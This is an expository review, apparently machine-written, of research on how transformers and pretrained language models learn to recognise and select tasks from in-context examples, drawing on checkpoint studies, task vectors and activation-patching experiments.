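Mixture-of-experts transformers have an explicit selector, a router that sends each token to a few specialised blocks. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) found that these models still forget old tasks severely, and attributes this mainly to the attention layers, which blend several signals before they reach the router.

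A more informative experiment would train a network on task families A, B and C together and then on C alone. If one shared selector had failed, performance on A and B should fall at about the same time, and repairing one component should restore both. A common shift could produce the same pattern, so the experiment would also have to show that the repaired component encodes the task family. If it does, inserting its activation from a B prompt should make the network apply B's method to an A prompt. Jiang and colleagues came closest to this test by intervening with task-specific vectors, but they measured whether the right answers returned, not whether the model switched to another chosen task.

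Experiments that add task selection to an existing solver avoid some of these ambiguities. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences that listed several attributes of one person or thing, with words that indicated the type of each attribute. The transformers learned the facts, but they failed on prompts that paired different subjects with the same type of attribute and left out those words, so the transformers had to infer the type from the examples.

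Further training on other sequences that required this kind of inference fixed the problem for all the subjects, even though those sequences included only some of them. Task vectors for the attribute type formed at the same time. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for a one-layer transformer that stores its facts in a frozen MLP block. Training only the attention is enough for this model to learn to infer the hidden relation.

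In these cases, the networks learned to select the task from examples after they had stored the facts, and could learn this separately from the facts. But the original training may have made this unusually easy. In the first experiment, the network had already learned to look up facts by type from words naming the attribute, so it only needed to produce a similar signal from the examples. Networks trained from the start on unlabelled mixtures receive no such signal, and their solvers may never develop a separate input for which task is active.

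## Checkpoints of large language models

Ordinary pretraining text is also an unlabelled mixture of tasks. A web page may contain a bilingual glossary, a list of countries and capitals or a column of sums, and a model predicts the next word better if it identifies which of these the text contains. But the tasks and their mixing proportions are unknown, so researchers can't calculate the Bayes mixture predictor for a language model or easily tell whether an error comes from a missing solver or a biased selector.

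Pretraining checkpoints are public for some open models, including Pythia and OLMo, so researchers can give each checkpoint the same prompts and compare the answers. These checkpoints are usually far apart. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, so 16 evenly spaced checkpoints are about 9,000 steps apart, while Kim and colleagues' small networks learned all six of their task families in about 5,000 steps.

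### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to track two parts of in-context learning separately. They tested 11 models on 16 classification datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt, and changed the examples' labels.

In one version of the prompts, each example had a label chosen at random from the task's own list. The model could recognise a familiar task, such as judging film reviews, but had to answer from what it already knew, so accuracy measured task recognition. In the other version, unrelated symbols consistently replaced the labels, so the model had to learn from the examples which symbol went with which kind of review, and accuracy measured task learning.

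Task recognition in this sense differs from selection in a synthetic mixture. It relies on knowledge already in the weights, so a low score could mean that the model failed to recognise the task or that it had learned little about sentiment in training. The symbols do not measure learning alone either, because a model that recognises sentiment only has to learn which symbol stands for which judgement.

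Wang and colleagues counted an interval between checkpoints as competition if either recognition or learning accuracy rose by more than one percentage point while the other fell by more than one point. The intensity is the fall divided by the rise. For instance, if recognition gains four points and learning loses two, the intensity is 0.5.

All the models showed some competition, and in some it occurred more than half the time. However, two scores that fluctuate independently also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the measure can't by itself show that one ability suppresses the other. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels (correlation −0.59). Even if that figure covers all 11 models, a correlation of this size would arise by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. Competition also often coincided with progress. In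 MiniCPM-2B, accuracy with correct labels tended to rise in 78% of the intervals with competition.

The evidence on model size is the cleanest, because the Pythia models share a training setup. Larger models showed competition earlier but, with one exception, less intensely on average. The researchers suggest that a larger model has enough neurons to use separate ones for each ability.

Researchers had to compare models from different developers to study data size and data order. Competition appeared later in models trained on more text. In MiniCPM-2B, competition and accuracy both rose when high-quality labelled data was added to the mixture. CrystalCoder-7B showed little competition when its training began to combine code with ordinary text, but more when the last stage reused some of that code. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the data.

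Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in the attention heads of fully trained models. Some heads raised the scores of all the task's labels, and others favoured the correct label over the rest. Removing the top 3% of the first group cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the second group reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

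The recognition heads were also more similar across datasets than the learning heads, which looks like a shared mechanism for selecting the task and separate mechanisms for solving each one. But the recognition heads only restrict the answer to a list of likely words, much as Saha and colleagues' networks first restricted their answers to the stones in the current chemistry. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, removing the recognition heads had little effect.

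### Task decodability

Han and colleagues used two groups of tasks. Within each group, the inputs looked alike, so the model had to infer the task from how the answers depended on the inputs. In one group of six, the answer was the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun or verb. In the other, it was the result of a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, on two five-digit binary numbers. These tasks are closer to a synthetic mixture than the sentiment tests are.

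The researchers used task decodability, the nearest-neighbour score they had also used for their small regression network, to measure how clearly the model represented the task. The score is the share of prompts whose task can be identified from the ten prompts with the most similar activations.

Across checkpoints of OLMo-7B, task decodability and accuracy rose together, as in the small network, but more gradually. Han and colleagues suggest that the rise is smoother because a language model learns many tasks at once. Their main curves also average over the tasks in each group, which may smooth the rise if individual tasks improve suddenly at different times.

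Almost everything a model does improves during pretraining, so two measures rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other. Activation patching in the finished Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence. Inserting the average activation for the correct task raised accuracy by up to about 14%, and inserting the average activation from prompts with random answers lowered it by up to about 15%. For tasks whose activations overlapped with those from the random-answer prompts, the gain was only about 2% and the loss about 6%.

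The researchers then trained either the first ten or the last ten layers of this model on the tasks. They also tried prompts that contained stronger clues about the task, without any further training. The table gives the average decodability, followed by the average accuracy.

| | Word types | Binary operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 / 25.5% | 0.43 / 26.2% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.95 / 69.4% | 0.85 / 90.2% |
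| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 / 33.9% | 0.43 / 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 / 34.4% | 0.90 / 57.2% |

Training the early layers helped much more, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that these layers encode the task and later layers carry it out. But changes in the early layers affect everything that follows, so this training may also have improved the solvers. Training the last ten layers could not have changed the decodability score, because the researchers measured it in an earlier layer.

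The other rows more clearly separate selecting a task from solving it. With the more informative prompt, the word tasks were as easy to decode as after early-layer training, but accuracy was only half as high, so a decodable task does not guarantee a correct answer. On the binary operations, late-layer training raised accuracy by 40 points without making the task easier to decode in the middle of the network. The trained layers may have become better at solving the tasks or learned to tell them apart on their own.

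### Task representations that come and go

How easily researchers can decode the task also depends on where in the prompt they look. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined every formatting token in prompts that listed questions and answers, each introduced by a letter and a colon. Their main tests used fully trained Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

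After the first complete example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks was active from the activation at almost any of these tokens, even when the researchers compared only tasks that shared a vocabulary. They then inserted the activations into prompts without examples to see whether the model would carry out the task. This usually worked only with the activation from the colon just before an answer. Inserting activations from most other tokens had almost no effect, even though the probe could identify the task from them.

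For 12 of the 14 tasks, the activation at that colon worked better when the prompt contained more examples, so it did accumulate information about the task. The two exceptions involved counting items in a short list. Even with 32 examples, inserting the activation recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the examples themselves.

When a prompt required a longer answer, with a different operation on each of several words, the inserted activation supported only the first operation. Usable representations of the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers, but inserting only those representations did not restore the whole task.

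These results count against the idea that a model settles on a task once and then holds it in a single vector. The model seems to keep evidence about the task throughout the prompt and build a usable signal when it has to answer. One shared selector could still build all these signals. However, Li and colleagues replaced one activation in one layer at a time, so some of the failures may have occurred only because the representation spans several layers or positions.

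A probe could therefore date task selection too early in a checkpoint study, by picking up information that the model cannot yet use.

Where task vectors form, they may cover only familiar tasks. Yan and colleagues tested 12 finished language models on tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. As the number of examples grew, the models' activations moved towards the vector for the correct task. When the researchers altered the words or answers unnaturally, the activations in at least 11 of the models stayed nearly at right angles to all the familiar task vectors. The small networks that they trained on frequent and rare tasks also handled unseen tasks in directions outside those of the stored tasks.

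### Which ability comes first

In at least one case, a language model could solve a task well before it could select that task from examples. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B two English sentences with their Spanish translations, followed by a new sentence. When the meaningless labels "X" and "Y" marked the two languages, the model was bad at producing the first token of the translation until about training step 50,000. It was better at the second token throughout, probably because the first token already shows that the answer is in Spanish.

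When the labels were "English" and "Spanish", the gap between the two tokens disappeared. The early checkpoints could evidently start a translation, but could not infer from two examples that the task was translation. The comparison covers only one task, with 100 prompts per checkpoint, but it is unusually direct because only the labels changed.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a different order with an invented grammar. Each prompt assigns endings to "small", "big", "one" and "many", then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words. Suppose "big" is *-or*, "one" is *-um* and "many" is *-nak*. The correct answer for "many big wugs" is then *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies the endings of the closest example, *zud-or-um* ("one big zud"), would answer *wug-or-um*.

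The researchers blocked attention from the answer to either the ending in that example or the word "many" in the question, and measured which block changed the preference between the two answers more. In OLMo-2-7B, the ending mattered more at first, but "many" came to matter more between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. The model's accuracy at choosing among four answers rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it did not reliably write the correct form itself until about 3.6 trillion.

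The model was thus responding to the request long before it could carry it out. Of 16 other series of checkpoints, only four ended with accuracy clearly above chance, and two of those showed the same order on every measure. When Yang and colleagues trained a model directly on the task, the two changes happened at the same time or accuracy improved first. The order therefore depends on the training data as well as the task.

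The two studies probably differ because their solvers require different things. A model can learn to translate by predicting ordinary bilingual text, where the surrounding words often name the languages, without learning to infer the task from bare examples. The invented endings change with every prompt, so the model has no stored answer to learn first. The word "many" also states part of the request, which makes responding to it easier than inferring a hidden rule.

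Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked attention heads in seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and the heads that carry task vectors appeared at about step 16,000. Many of the task-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but they found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps heads learn to carry task vectors, although some heads may simply perform both functions.

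In the finished models, removing the task-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with examples much more than removing the other induction heads did. Yet this accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared, so early checkpoints apparently managed some tasks without strong task vectors. The task-vector heads may also seem to appear late partly because the solvers were not ready earlier. A task-vector head's score measures how much its output helps the model produce the right answer, so it stays low if the model can't yet solve the task, whatever the head encodes.

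Liu and colleagues found that tasks with similar task vectors also had similar learning curves. They used these similarities to predict the curves of combined tasks that they had left out, and the predictions explained on average 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But tasks with similar vectors may share much of their solver, so this link doesn't show that they share a selector.

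### Output layers and training interventions

The earliest dates have a further problem, because the model's output layer, which turns its final activations into word scores, is also still learning. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the step-1,000 checkpoint of Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the finished model's output layer to the same activation, the preference reversed. The activation already contained the information needed for the right answer, but the checkpoint's own output layer did not yet express it.

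Pythia's output layer reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 600 to 1,600. The first rise in accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt observed came around this time, so it may partly reflect better output layers. The date for induction heads is more reliable because it comes from attention patterns, and step 16,000 is well after the reorganisation.

He and colleagues tested the effect by training small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. Faster learning made correct answers appear sooner relative to when the information appeared in the activations, and had little effect on the final loss. Unlike a series of published checkpoints, experiments like this can show what causes a change.

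Yang and colleagues also intervened in the training of partly trained SmolLM2 models. In one experiment, they penalised ten attention heads for attending to the ending in the closest example. Those heads almost stopped doing so, but that ending still had more influence than the requested word, and the model still never wrote the correct form. Training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings, followed by requests for them, changed both results. As with Gao and Gao's gate, the mechanism formed when the training data made it useful. But the documents rewarded reading the request and building the answer together, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned these as separate abilities.
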